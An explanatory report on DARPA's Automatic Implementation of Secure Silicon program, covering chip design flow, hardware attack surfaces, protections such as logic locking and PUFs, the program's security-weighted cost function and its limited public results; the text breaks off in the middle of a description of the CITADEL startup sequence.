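# DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) and the cost of building security into chips

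## Chip design, embedded security and the AISS program

Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in March 2019 and paid companies and universities to develop software that would build defenses into a chip while engineers were still designing it. The software would also show them how much each defense would slow the chip and increase its size and power consumption.

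Unlike security software, embedded security consists of circuitry. A chip may keep a cryptographic key in a region that no program can read, check the signature on its firmware before running it, or carry an identity that a counterfeiter cannot copy. Adding these features means designing, testing and paying for more transistors. The cost of doing so became a question first for military equipment and connected devices, and later for the chips that train and run AI models.

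### From architecture to silicon

A chip begins as an architecture, which specifies what the chip must do, how fast, within what power budget, and which large blocks will do it. Most computing devices now use a system on chip (SoC), one chip that combines processors, memory, accelerators and interfaces. The design team usually licenses many of these as IP blocks (for "intellectual property"), ready-made circuit designs that vendors sell for use in many different chips. The team then describes the chip's logic in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like program code. Engineers call this description the register-transfer level (RTL), because it specifies which values move between which storage cells, or registers, on each tick of the clock.

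From there, electronic design automation (EDA) software, or design tools for short, carries out most of the steps. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (Koblah, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, while trying to meet limits on area, power and delay. Engineers add circuitry for testing the finished chip and set the floorplan, which is the size and rough position of each block. A place-and-route tool then positions the gates and draws the wires, trying other arrangements if signals arrive too late. The result is a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Sending the layout to the factory, or foundry, is called tape-out. The foundry makes a set of photomasks from the layout and prints the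 layers one after another onto silicon wafers. Other firms often test, package and distribute the chips.

Security gets harder to add with each of these steps. A protection is a circuit, so adding one after the floorplan is set displaces other blocks, and engineers have to repeat the placement, routing and timing checks. Koblah and colleagues cite a "rule of ten", by which the cost of dealing with a bug or security flaw grows tenfold with each completed step. By this rule, a flaw costs ten times more to fix after synthesis than at RTL, and perhaps 1,000 times more in a device already in the field than in a design that has yet to reach the foundry. The rule is too rough for budgeting, but it reflects the fact that manufacturers can often patch a chip's firmware and can't patch its gates. In its announcement of AISS, DARPA (2019) described adding security to a finished design as "nearly impossible".

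Some weaknesses come from features that a chip needs. Factories have to test chips, so designers link the registers into scan chains. In test mode, a tester can shift the registers' contents out through a few pins and compare them with the expected values. Pearce, Karri and Tan (2022), in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, work through an attack in which someone uses a scan chain to read intermediate values from an encryption circuit and works out the secret key, although the key never enters the chain. Leaving the test pins unconnected helps only until the attacker opens the package. Fuses and access passwords are better, but Pearce and colleagues expect that an attacker with the chip and enough time could defeat them too. Designers who want stronger protection have to plan it while laying out the test circuitry.

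Design teams get little help with security. Conventional design tools optimize for area, power and delay, and Koblah and colleagues describe most design engineers as either untrained in security or expert in only one part of it. Security also has no agreed unit, whereas area is measured in square millimeters and power in watts. Pearce and colleagues treat the trade-off between security and other design goals as an open problem, partly because researchers use different metrics to evaluate the same protection. AISS needed a numerical measure of security for its planned cost function, which would weigh power, area, speed and security (PASS) against one another.

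### One-off and recurring costs

A chip company pays some costs once per design and others for every chip. The one-off costs are engineers' time, verification (checking that the design does what it should), design tools and masks. The recurring costs are silicon area, packaging and testing, and the buyer also pays for the electricity the chip uses. Security adds to both kinds of cost. For each design, engineers have to choose a protection, connect it to the rest of the chip and verify it. The protection then takes up silicon on every chip, and it may draw power or slow down a signal path for as long as the chip runs. Engineers call these additions overhead, and usually give them as a percentage of the unprotected design's area, power or delay.

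Making more chips spreads the one-off cost of security over more units but barely changes the recurring cost, which largely explains who had secure chips in 2019. Serge Leef, the DARPA program manager in charge of AISS, pointed out that large semiconductor companies could employ specialists to build security by hand into products with high sales. Mid-size chip companies, system houses and start-ups made fewer chips and had neither the staff nor the economic reason to do the same, so most chips went largely unprotected. Goodenough, in *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program*, described the aim from the viewpoint of Arm, a processor designer taking part in the program, as reaching a product's goals for power, performance, area and security at a lower one-off engineering cost. AISS was thus mainly an attempt to reduce the one-off cost. For the recurring cost, its tools could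 at best help a designer find protection whose overhead a given product could bear.

Both costs matter for AI accelerators, the chips built to train or run AI models, such as data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). A governance feature is a function on such a chip that lets an outside party, such as a government that controls exports, check or limit where or how the owner uses it. The most obvious reason to want one is to prevent smuggling. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), a federal indictment accuses the owner of a Californian technology company of smuggling more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China. In another case, which Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech* covered in March 2026, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors, which would work less well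 if each chip could prove where it was. But the chip's buyer gains nothing from such a function, and its maker has to fit it into a product that competes on speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tightening the security of an AI chip may mean delaying or changing the whole chip, against the maker's commercial interest. The argument over governance features depends heavily on whether they come closer to taking up a fraction of a percent of the chip or to adding a year to its schedule.

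### Four ways to attack a chip

DARPA organized AISS around four attack surfaces: side channels, reverse engineering, the supply chain and malicious hardware. Each has a well-documented case.

A side-channel attack extracts secrets from a chip's power use, emissions or timing rather than by breaking the mathematics of its encryption. Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab demonstrated one on the YubiKey 5, a small hardware token for logging in to websites. The token contains a secure element, a microcontroller that the manufacturer Infineon designed to store secrets and compute with them. The duration of one step in its signature calculation depended on secret values, and a probe held near the chip could detect the difference in its electromagnetic emissions. A few minutes of recording were enough to recover the secret key and clone the token. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14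 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, the international certification scheme for security products. NinjaLab adds that the attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and skill, and that using the token is still safer than going without one. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce the result. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library, the code running on the chip, so paying for dedicated security silicon does not guarantee that a company's keys stay secret.

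Reverse engineering means working out a design from the finished chip, whether to copy it or to look for weaknesses. The Mifare Classic, a contactless smart-card chip, relied on a cipher that its maker kept secret. MIT Technology Review's *How Smart Is a Smart Card?* (2008) put sales of the chip at more than a billion and listed London's Oyster card and Boston's CharlieCard among its uses. In 2008 Nohl, Evans and colleagues showed in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that they had reconstructed the cipher from the silicon, using a mostly automated analysis of circuit images and a study of the card's communications. Nohl's slides for the Black Hat security conference (2008) list acetone and fuming nitric acid to free the chip, polishing by machine or with sandpaper to expose one layer at a time, panorama software to stitch the photographs together, and an optical microscope that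 cost less than $1,000. That low cost does not apply to a current AI accelerator, whose transistors are far too small for an optical microscope. A foundry, however, already holds the layout and can extract the netlist directly from it, as Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*.

Supply-chain attacks, in DARPA's use of the term, include counterfeiting, cloning, recycling, re-marking and over-production, in which a foundry makes more chips than the customer ordered and sells the surplus. The best-documented cases are rather low-tech. Between 2009 and 2016, Rogelio Vasquez, a parts dealer in Orange County, California, bought used and discarded chips from Chinese suppliers. The suppliers had pulled them off scrap circuit boards, sanded away the markings and printed new ones, and Vasquez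 sold them as new parts from makers such as Xilinx, Analog Devices and Intel. Some ended up in a classified US Air Force weapon system. The US Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* records that he also had a testing laboratory in China write a second version of its report, without the inspection results that would have exposed the fraud. The buyers relied on markings and paperwork, both of which Vasquez could forge. A chip with a built-in identity, or a circuit that measures its own age, would have been harder to fake.

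Malicious hardware, or a hardware Trojan, is a harmful circuit hidden in a design. A closely related case involves a smart card chip, the FM11RF08S, which Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. The chip was an unlicensed product compatible with the Mifare Classic, advertised as more secure than its predecessor. In *MIFARE Classic*, Philippe Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab reports that it has an undocumented command protected by a secret key, which he cracked. Anyone who knows that key can recover every key a card's users have set after a few minutes with the card. Older cards from several manufacturers had a similar backdoor that shared a different key. Because the backdoor recurs across product generations, it looks more like a designer's decision than factory tampering. Defense planners worry about Trojans that an outsider secretly adds to somebody else's chip, but the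 effect on the buyer is much the same.

The table gives working definitions of the main protections designers can use against these attacks. The definitions largely follow Koblah and colleagues and Raj and colleagues.

| Protection | What it is | Mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A small protected part of a chip that holds keys and checks the firmware before the rest of the system relies on it | Altered firmware, stolen keys |
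| Attestation | A signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or state that an outsider can check | Counterfeits, tampering |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | A circuit that derives a chip's identity from random variation in manufacturing | Counterfeits, cloning |
| Logic locking | Extra gates that let a circuit work correctly only after someone loads a secret key | Reverse engineering, over-production |
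| Active metering | Extra states in a chip's control logic that keep each new chip locked until the design's owner releases it | Over-production |
| Camouflaging | Gates whose function is hard to recognize in an image of the chip | Reverse engineering |
| Watermark | A harmless modification by which the owner can recognize a stolen design | Piracy of IP blocks |
| Silicon odometer | A circuit that measures how far a chip has aged | Recycled chips sold as new |
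| Masking | Mixing secret values with random numbers during a calculation, so that power use and emissions reveal less | Side channels |
| Active shield | A mesh of signal-carrying wires over sensitive circuits that detects cutting or probing | Physical probing |

None of these is a complete defense. An attacker who buys one unlocked copy of a logic-locked chip can feed it inputs, observe the outputs and use them to narrow down the key. Koblah and colleagues also describe protections that conflict with each other. For example, researchers on logic locking often report that the more a scheme resists the standard attack of this type, the less a wrong key disturbs the circuit's output. A designer therefore has to choose a combination of protections, at a strength that suits the product, and accept the overhead of each.

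### The program

DARPA announced AISS on March 25, 2019 as part of the second phase of its Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a five-year effort worth more than $1.5 billion in domestic, government and defense electronics. Leef, a program manager, said the motive was time. Designing a modern chip took six to nine months, he said, and "twice as long if you want to make that same design secure". This was his estimate, and the announcement gave no data for it. It covers only design time, not how much larger or slower the secured chip would be.

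The formal solicitation, HR001119S0044, followed on April 3, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye built-in trusted computing and cyber security* (2019). It set out a 48-month program in three phases of 15, 18 and 15 months, with two technical areas. The first was security, an on-chip subsystem that would implement the defenses and communicate with services outside the chip. The second was the platform that the subsystem would protect, made up of the processor, memory and accelerators. DARPA asked for a cloud-based design environment that would support both an open-source RISC-V processor and a commercial Arm one. It also wanted methods for checking that third-party IP blocks were authentic and had not been altered before they reached a design, since a secure subsystem is of limited use next to a compromised block. Full proposals were due on May 20, 2019.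 DARPA expected to award several contracts, starting around October of that year, and to spend about $75 million, though it made that forecast before any award and the final amount may have differed.

The start slipped. On May 27, 2020, about seven months after the expected date, DARPA (2020) named two teams:

- Synopsys, a design-tool company, with Arm, Boeing, the chip-monitoring company UltraSoC and three universities: Texas A&M, UC San Diego and the University of Florida, the last through its Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research.
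- Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, with IBM, the University of Arkansas and the University of Florida.

Synopsys and Northrop Grumman were each to develop an Arm-based architecture with its own security engine, a configurable subsystem that acts as a root of trust and adds further defenses. Synopsys also led the work on generating whole chips automatically around such an engine. The published member lists omitted the University of Maryland, which Goodenough named as one of Arm's academic collaborators, and a partner at Purdue University mentioned by UC San Diego (2020). The San Diego group, led by the engineer Sujit Dey, had the task closest to AI. It was to develop a framework that would let developers of machine-vision and machine-learning algorithms describe an application at a high level and get an efficient combination of software and accelerator hardware for it.

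Once the teams were in place, Leef set a more specific goal of cutting the time "from architecture to security-hardened RTL" from one year to one week, at a substantially lower cost. Borza (2020), in *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program*, written for Synopsys, gave the same reduction but for a security-hardened "product", which is a much larger promise. RTL is at best the halfway point of a design. Synthesis, layout, timing, masks and fabrication all come after it, and a tool that fully met Leef's target would have left the time and cost of those steps about the same. Borza said the work would take four years, which from June 2020 runs to mid-2024, and expected the program to influence the security in Synopsys products five to 15 years later.

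## How AISS planned to trade security against area, power and speed

To produce hardened RTL in a week, the AISS tools would have to make many of the choices that specialists make by hand, including how much area, power and speed to give up for a given protection. DARPA, its contractors and Leef explained the method in announcements, interviews and slides between 2019 and 2022. The numbers they gave are targets and illustrations, not measurements from a chip.

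### The processor and the security engine

In its launch announcement, DARPA described the intended product as an SoC with a processor partition tailored to the application and a security partition containing the defenses. DARPA considered this design new because most systems had no security partition, which was complex and costly to integrate. The tools would generate both partitions. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, they would also customize the processors, memories, accelerators and on-chip connections to work well with the security subsystem. With a separate partition, a company can also put the same security engine into several chips and spread its one-time design cost across them.

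The main component of the security partition is the security engine. Leef (2022), in *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design*, a talk he gave after moving from DARPA to Microsoft, presented engines for the Arm, Synopsys ARC and open-source RISC-V processor families. Each engine is a small computer inside the chip, with its own working memory, read-only memory and cryptographic unit, connected by a private bus. The main processor sends it requests, for example to sign a message, and receives the result without handling the key.

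Beyond this core, the simplest of the three engines adds little more than timers, serial ports and control functions. The other two add some or all of these features: a PUF, an odometer, logic locking, watermarking, a random number generator, a firewall, and a monitor that checks the chip while it runs. UltraSoC supplied this kind of monitoring technology to the Synopsys team. In the interview article *A Marriage of IC Security with System-Level Synthesis* (2020), its chief executive, Rupert Baines, compared the technology to a burglar alarm and TrustZone, Arm's system for isolating trusted software, to a lock.

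Designers could configure each engine to meet their requirements for power, area, speed and security, so a cheap chip could leave out blocks that an expensive one needs. Leef also wanted the engines' security policies to be upgradable after the chips were deployed. An upgrade could change which requests an engine accepts or how it reacts to an alarm, but it could not add a circuit that had been left out of the chip.

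The engine also needs a service outside the chip to keep track of keys, certificates, watermarks, policies and the chips themselves. DARPA assigned Northrop Grumman and IBM to develop this as a cloud service called the Asset Management Infrastructure. They planned to build on technology they had developed under SHIELD, an earlier DARPA program, and to store the records in a distributed ledger, a database that several parties hold copies of.

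Leef's slides show how such a service would work over a chip's life. When the chip first powers up on the wafer, the tester reads its unique identity and stores it on a secure server. The manufacturer later loads keys and enables the features the customer has bought. Once the chip is on a circuit board, an authorized party can sign the device based on the chip's identity. The service can then deliver firmware updates and check for counterfeits. A cloned chip would fail the check because its identity was never on the server. Raj and colleagues later designed a security subsystem along the same lines, with a small processor, plug-in protections and a cloud service for keys.

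### Assisted, automated and optimized composition

Leef planned three ways of assembling a chip, each leaving the engineer fewer decisions than the one before. He explained them using the example of a controller for a car's power doors and windows.

In assisted composition, the engineer picks the components. Leef's example has an Arm M0 processor (a small, low-power design), 512 MB of memory, some standard interfaces, a PUF, storage for ten keys, an encryption block and a custom block. The tool then integrates them. Engineers otherwise do this by hand, which Leef saw as one source of human error in a design. But the engineer still has to know what a PUF is for and why the controller needs ten keys.

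In automated composition, the engineer picks a configuration from menus and the tool generates the system. The automotive platform in Leef's example offers three options each for the processor, memory, network and interface, and its security module offers three each for PUF size, key store size, storage type and connection. The engineer chooses, for example, an M0, 128 MB of memory, a simple car network, a small PUF and a small key store. These eight menus alone allow 3⁸, or 6,561, different chips. The platform's developers have decided in advance which parts belong together, so the engineer needs less expertise but has less freedom.

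In optimized composition, the engineer states goals and leaves the choice of parts to the tool:

1. The engineer selects a platform and gives weights to performance, size, power and security.
2. The tool assembles candidate architectures and quickly estimates how each would do on all four.
3. A cost function combines the estimates into one score, and the tool uses the scores to search for better candidates.
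4. The tool presents the best architectures, and the engineer assesses them and selects one.

Leef expected the search to cover billions of possible solutions. A single machine scoring a billion candidates in a week would have about 0.6 milliseconds for each. Search algorithms skip most candidates, and a cloud service can spread the rest across many machines, but nobody could simulate a serious attack on every design the tool considers. The method therefore depends on fast estimates. Leef said that good ones existed for performance and size, but that AISS would have to drive the discovery of fast estimates for power and security.

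The program's timetable followed roughly the same progression. *How Does EDA Form the Basis for Designing Secure Systems?* (Cron and Wang, 2020), written for Synopsys, described the first phase as putting a security system together, the second as adding some automation and the third as optimization. The phases were planned to last 15, 18 and 15 months. Optimization, which had the most unsolved research, came last, leaving little time if it proved difficult.

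### The cost function and its weights

Design tools have been able to weigh two goals against each other for about 40 years, as Leef pointed out. He wrote this older problem as S(a\*Performance, b\*Size), where a and b are weights that express how much each goal matters. AISS would add power and then security:

S(a\*Performance, b\*Size, c\*Power, d\*Security)

In its final form the function has a separate weight for each attack surface in place of the single one for security:

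S(a\*Performance, b\*Size, c\*Power, {d\*SideChannel, e\*SupplyChain, f\*RevEngineering, g\*MalHardware})

The table gives the weights Leef used as examples, all between 1 and 9. The last four columns divide up the security goal.

| Product | Performance | Size | Power | Security | Side channel | Reverse engineering | Supply chain | Malicious hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-door controller | 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
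| Lawn sprinkler | 2 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Engine control | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Guided projectile | 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Network router | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Mobile phone | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Smart watch | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Leef did not define S. The simplest reading is a weighted sum, in which the tool multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the tool has scored two candidate designs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, so a high score for size means a small chip and a high score for power means low consumption. The scores here are invented. Design A is small, fast and poorly protected. Design B is much better protected, and its main drawback is its larger area.

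| | Performance | Size | Power | Security | Total with car-door weights | Total with router weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **13.5** | 15.9 |
| Design B | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12.2 | **18.65** |

With the car-door weights (2, 9, 3, 3), A scores 1.8 + 8.1 + 2.7 + 0.9 = 13.5 and B scores 1.7 + 5.4 + 2.4 + 2.7 = 12.2. With the router weights (9, 5, 1, 8), A scores 8.1 + 4.5 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 15.9 and B scores 7.65 + 3 + 0.8 + 7.2 = 18.65. Changing the weights reverses the ranking, as Leef intended. He wanted to replace what he called "rigid" synthesis, which handled a consumer gadget and a weapon in much the same way.

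A drawback of a weighted sum is that a heavy weight on size can let a small chip win despite poor security. In the car-door case, A would beat B by 12.6 to 12.5 even if A had no security at all and B had a perfect security score. Setting a minimum would prevent this. If the engineer required a security score of at least 0.5, the tool would discard A before adding up the scores. Leef's examples use weights, but DARPA's announcement of the teams referred to designers specifying "constraints" on power, area, speed and security. A tool could use both, and a buyer who needs assurance would want a minimum security score.

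Only the proportions of the weights matter in a weighted sum. Leef gave security a 7 for both the phone and the guided projectile, but it makes up 22% of the phone's total and 32% of the projectile's, because the phone has high weights for everything. The car-door controller's four attack weights sum to 15, against 14 for performance, size and power together. If a tool substituted them for the single security weight of 3, security would rise from 18% of the total to 52%, although the engineer's priorities had not changed. Splitting the 3 in proportion to the attack weights keeps security at 18% and gives 1.4 for the supply chain, 1.0 for reverse engineering, 0.4 for side channels and 0.2 for malicious hardware. Leef did not say which method he intended.

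### Why security resists a single number

The worked example assumes a security score of 0.9 for B, but producing such a score is the hardest part of the plan. Cron and Wang noted that a cost function needs both a measure of security and a number for what a given risk would cost the company, and that the industry would have to standardize both. According to *Holistic Hardware Security Assessment Framework* (2021), architects can compare the speed of two processors with benchmarks but have no equivalent for security.

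Measures that a tool can easily count, such as key length, may be poor guides to security. Cron and Wang imagined designers increasing protection by moving from a 128-bit lock to a 256-bit one, or from a watermark of 50 steps to one of 1,000. Each extra bit in a circuit's lock doubles the number of possible keys, which would matter a great deal if attackers tried keys one at a time. But *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022) explains how attackers can narrow down the key if they have the locked netlist and a working chip whose scan chain they can access. A solver program finds an input for which at least two keys would produce different outputs. The attackers apply that input to the working chip and discard every key that gives a different output from the chip's. They repeat this with new inputs until no input can separate the remaining keys. One answer may eliminate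 an enormous number of keys, so the attack can find the right key in a few hours even when there are a great many to choose from.

Ahmed and colleagues, who include Cron and Borza of Synopsys, review better measures of a lock. One is the probability that a wrong key produces a wrong output, but designing for a high probability can conflict with resisting the solver. Another is the number of rounds the solver needs. Since some rounds take much longer than others, a lock that needs more rounds may still take less time to break. So two reasonable measures can rank designs differently, even for one protection against one kind of attack.

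A chip also contains many blocks, and their scores don't just add up. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of an encryption block that engineers have already tested against attackers who measure its power use. On a finished chip, the block shares its power supply with its neighbors, so an attacker sees the consumption of everything running at once. This extra noise may make the block safer than it was in isolation. Other changes during integration can weaken a block, and a defense against one threat can make the chip more vulnerable to another. A tool that added up the scores in a catalog of blocks would miss these effects.

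If the tool underestimates a block's security, the company pays for area and power it doesn't need. If it overestimates, the designers may leave out a necessary countermeasure. Ahmed and colleagues present the option of leaving out shielding as a benefit of accurate estimation, since a block that is safe enough without it saves effort, area, power and money. If the estimate is too high, though, the same decision sends an unprotected chip to the foundry. In the router example, B wins only while its security score is above about 0.56. If its true score were 0.5, B would still be clearly more secure, but A should win on Leef's weights, by 15.9 to 15.45. Leef's stated aim was a measurable "relative" goodness, but the tool needs more than a security ranking here. It needs an estimate of how much more secure B is, to weigh that difference against B's extra area.

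The search makes the problem worse. If a thousand candidates are equally secure and otherwise alike, but some security estimates are too high and others too low, a tool that looks for the highest score will pick the candidate whose security it has overestimated the most. A larger search is more likely to find such an error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A design team can reduce it by testing the few finalists much more thoroughly, and Leef's plan allows for this because an engineer reviews the best candidates. But AISS was meant mainly to help engineers without security training, who would struggle to notice that a score is too high. Cron and Wang planned to hide some of the protections' workings inside the tools, so that fewer people would know how to defeat them. That would also make the protections harder for customers to check.

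In his 2022 talk, Leef proposed a tool for physical layout, a later stage of design than the one AISS automated. The tool would cover sensitive wires and cells with other shapes so that an attacker could not probe them. He suggested accepting a 10% loss in power, performance and area in return for blocking 90% of the specified shapes. This narrower goal is easier to measure because software can calculate both figures from the layout. But blocking 90% of the shapes may not stop an attacker, who needs only one useful gap.

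### From one year to one week

Cron and Wang stated the target for reaching hardened RTL a little more cautiously than Leef, as cutting the time "from one year, to one month, even one week". In his 2022 talk, Leef said that a chip takes nine to 12 months to design and that even a low-complexity SoC costs more than $30 million. He blamed manual integration, long simulation runs and tools that optimize one block at a time.

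Slow simulation is the clearest obstacle to finishing a design in a week. In his slides for *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, Leef (2021) described functional verification as the bottleneck in chip development and put the speed of simulating a whole chip in full detail at less than ten clock cycles per second. At that rate, a week of simulation covers at most about six million cycles, or six milliseconds of operation for a one-gigahertz chip. Companies run many simulations in parallel, and special hardware emulators reach about 1.5 million cycles per second, but Leef described the emulators as expensive and inflexible. A team could hardly verify a new design from scratch in a week, so the target makes sense only if the developers of the platform and its blocks have done most of the checking beforehand, and the tool combines the blocks according to rules known to be safe.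 That work would still take time and money, but many products could share the cost.

The protections also complicate the remaining checks. Engineers routinely compare successive versions of a design to confirm that they behave identically. A lock adds registers and gates that the earlier version lacks, and Cron and Wang noted that the verification tools must still recognize the original logic among them. Synthesis tools simplify circuits and could remove a protection that an earlier step inserted. Each tool therefore has to pass information about the protections to the next, and the keys and watermarks have to remain usable when the chip is in the field.

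In Leef's 2021 list of DARPA programs, the next stage of design, from RTL to finished layout, belonged to a separate project that was still only a concept.

### Who would use the tools

Leef divided potential users into four classes:

- **Large chip companies**, such as Intel, Broadcom and Qualcomm, already had expert teams.
- **Mid-size chip and system companies**, such as NXP, Cisco and Nokia, recognized the problem but lacked the means and the motive to solve it by hand.
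- **Defense contractors**, such as Honeywell, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed, had deep expertise in short supply, and applied it unevenly to particular chips.
- **System integrators**, such as Ring, Fitbit and August, which make connected home and fitness devices, had no interest, because they had no in-house skills and wanted to reach the market quickly.

With better tools, a defense contractor could spread its security specialists over more chips, and a mid-size company could manage with fewer. Deirdre Hanford, then Synopsys's chief security officer, told Land (2022, *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation*) that the system should serve designers who are not security experts and also make experts more efficient. The integrators are the hardest to reach, because a cheaper tool does little for a company that doesn't want the security it adds.

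Leef's answer was to make security a default. In his 2020 interview he compared AISS to putting fluoride in the water supply, which authorities did once it was clear that people wouldn't take tablets. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AISS users choose how much weight to give security, while people drinking tap water don't choose their fluoride dose. Leef himself gave the lawn sprinkler a security weight of 1.

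The planned designs were also small. According to the same interview, Leef eventually aimed for complete devices of up to several hundred thousand gates. A simple gate takes about four transistors, so that is one or two million transistors, while the Nvidia GPU in Leef's 2021 slides has 54 billion. A security engine could take up a small part of a chip of any size, but AISS did not plan to generate whole chips on the scale of an AI accelerator. Companies that make such accelerators also tend to resemble Leef's first class, with expert teams and high sales, so they had less to gain from automation than the mid-size companies did.

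### Defending only the inner perimeter

Leef's 2021 slides divide a chip's defenses into an outer and an inner perimeter. The outer perimeter includes off-chip key management, tracking of chips in the supply chain and checks on the origin of IP blocks. The inner perimeter consists of structures on the chip. AISS would secure only the inner perimeter, and its designers were to assume that attackers had broken through the outer one.

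For each attack surface, Leef spelled out what the attacker has already achieved:

| Attack surface | Assumed starting point | On-chip response |
|---|---|---|
| Side channel | The attacker can listen to the chip's emissions | Reduce the emissions |
| Reverse engineering | The attacker has the design files | Lock and obfuscate the logic |
| Supply chain | The attacker can make perfect clones | Authenticate, provision and meter each chip |
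| Malicious hardware | The attacker has inserted a hidden function | Monitor the chip and detect the function as it runs |

These demanding assumptions suit an industry in which designs pass through many companies, because a defense that works against someone who holds the layout doesn't depend on the foundry's honesty. The program also kept some perimeter defenses. DARPA wanted methods for checking IP blocks, and Hanford described a cloud-based design environment with tight access controls and a record of every design as it moved through the workflow.

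The inner defenses still depend on parts of the outer one. Leef acknowledged that the chip needs some off-chip support. A locked chip has to get its key from somewhere, and an authentication check needs a trustworthy list of genuine identities. If attackers take over the service that stores the keys, they can unlock surplus chips or add clones to the list, even though the circuits on the chip work as designed. The instruction to "assume the outer perimeter is compromised" therefore can't apply equally to the whole perimeter, because a strict reading would rule out this service.

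The four attack surfaces also leave out some physical attacks. Leef defined a side-channel attacker as someone who listens, whereas a fault-injection attacker interferes with the chip. A brief drop in the supply voltage, for example, can make a circuit store a wrong value, and the resulting errors can help reveal a secret key. Ahmed and colleagues treat fault injection as a fifth threat alongside versions of the AISS four, and note that researchers have caused such faults remotely, through software that controls the voltage. In his 2021 list, Leef assigned the simulation of fault attacks to a different DARPA program, and in a 2022 talk he cited researchers who had used optical probing to read decrypted configuration data from a commercial chip. These omissions matter more when a chip has to resist its own owner, as with a governance feature that the owner would like to disable. The owner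 can open the package, adjust the voltage and keep trying for as long as they have chips.

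## What the AISS teams built and how it was tested

DARPA and its contractors described the planned design flow in some detail but published much less about the results. The public evidence of prototypes is mainly a short list on a researcher's website and, less directly, a security subsystem from the researcher's university. DARPA also paid a separate team to attack the other teams' work, and that team described its methods before it began.

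### The public record

In January 2026, DARPA's official web page for the program, *AISS*, still described goals and named no prototype, test chip or product. Counting from June 2020, when Synopsys (2020) announced its contract, the four-year program should have ended about a year and a half earlier.

The slides Leef showed in July 2021, around the end of the first phase, already outlined the three security engines. AISS still lacked the fast security estimates a tool would need to choose among them.

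DARPA's budget request to Congress for fiscal year 2020, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), does not mention AISS by name. Two plans under the heading "Beyond Scaling - Design" appear to match the program, though this is an inference. One was to define security levels and metrics and to set up security infrastructure on and off the chip. The other was to choose demonstration platforms and develop interface standards for a secure design flow. DARPA requested $40 million under this heading, which also covered automated layout and open-source IP blocks, so the amount meant for AISS cannot be determined from the total.

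Neither these documents nor the contractors' announcements report that a tool produced hardened RTL in a week or that the full optimizer worked. These sources are only part of the public record, and such a result would most likely appear in DARPA's budget justifications for fiscal years 2021 to 2026, talks at Electronics Resurgence Initiative summits or papers that acknowledge AISS funding. Both goals are therefore unconfirmed, though the program may have met them.

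The lack of a named product is weak evidence about whether the program succeeded. Borza expected it to influence Synopsys products after five to 15 years, a period that began only in 2025. Licensing may also have slowed some teams. Leef's slides describe DARPA Toolbox, which gave DARPA's research teams cheap access to commercial design tools and IP blocks. The licenses covered proof-of-concept work, and the teams could not sell anything they derived from it or use those results in production. An AISS team that relied on such a license would have needed a different one before turning a prototype into a product.

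### The University of Florida prototype

Patanjali SLPSK, a postdoctoral researcher who worked at the University of Florida, lists four outcomes of the project on a web page titled *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*. The main one is a proof-of-concept SoC with hardware and firmware that support PUFs, logic locking and watermarking of IP blocks. The second is a standard wrapper, a layer of circuitry around an IP block that helps integrate blocks with different security needs. The other two are a method for delivering keys and other secrets while the chip starts up, and a language for users to describe their security requirements.

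These outcomes address obstacles to the AISS plan. A common wrapper saves engineers from connecting each protection to each block by hand, and a requirements language could suit designers who don't know which protections they need. But the list is a participant's own summary, and it gives no date, chip size, overhead figure or account of an attack. SLPSK does not say whether the SoC was made in silicon, run on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) or only simulated.

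### CITADEL

CITADEL, a later security subsystem from the same university, has much in common with this prototype, and its paper reports overhead figures. Raj and colleagues, including SLPSK, cite AISS as the inspiration for their threat model, the list of attackers and attacks that a design has to withstand. Their paper does not acknowledge AISS funding, and neither the paper nor SLPSK's page identifies CITADEL as the AISS prototype. The similar wrappers and startup method suggest a shared line of work. CITADEL's figures are evidence of how much overhead an AISS-like engine might add, but it would be a mistake to report them as the program's own results.

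CITADEL's controller is a small RISC-V processor with 64 KB of memory and its own firmware. Plug-in blocks around it handle encryption, hashing, key storage and control of the PUF. The controller reaches the rest of the chip through wrappers. Most IP blocks already have a test wrapper that follows the IEEE 1500 standard and gives a tester access to registers inside the block. Raj and colleagues extend this wrapper so the controller can use the same access to read the block's PUF and load its unlocking key.

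The startup sequence enforces the protections:

1. CITADEL boots first, while a switch in each wrapper holds the protected blocks in reset.
2. It sends an interrupt to the main processor over separate wires, because the main bus is still asleep. The processor wakes the bus and replies.
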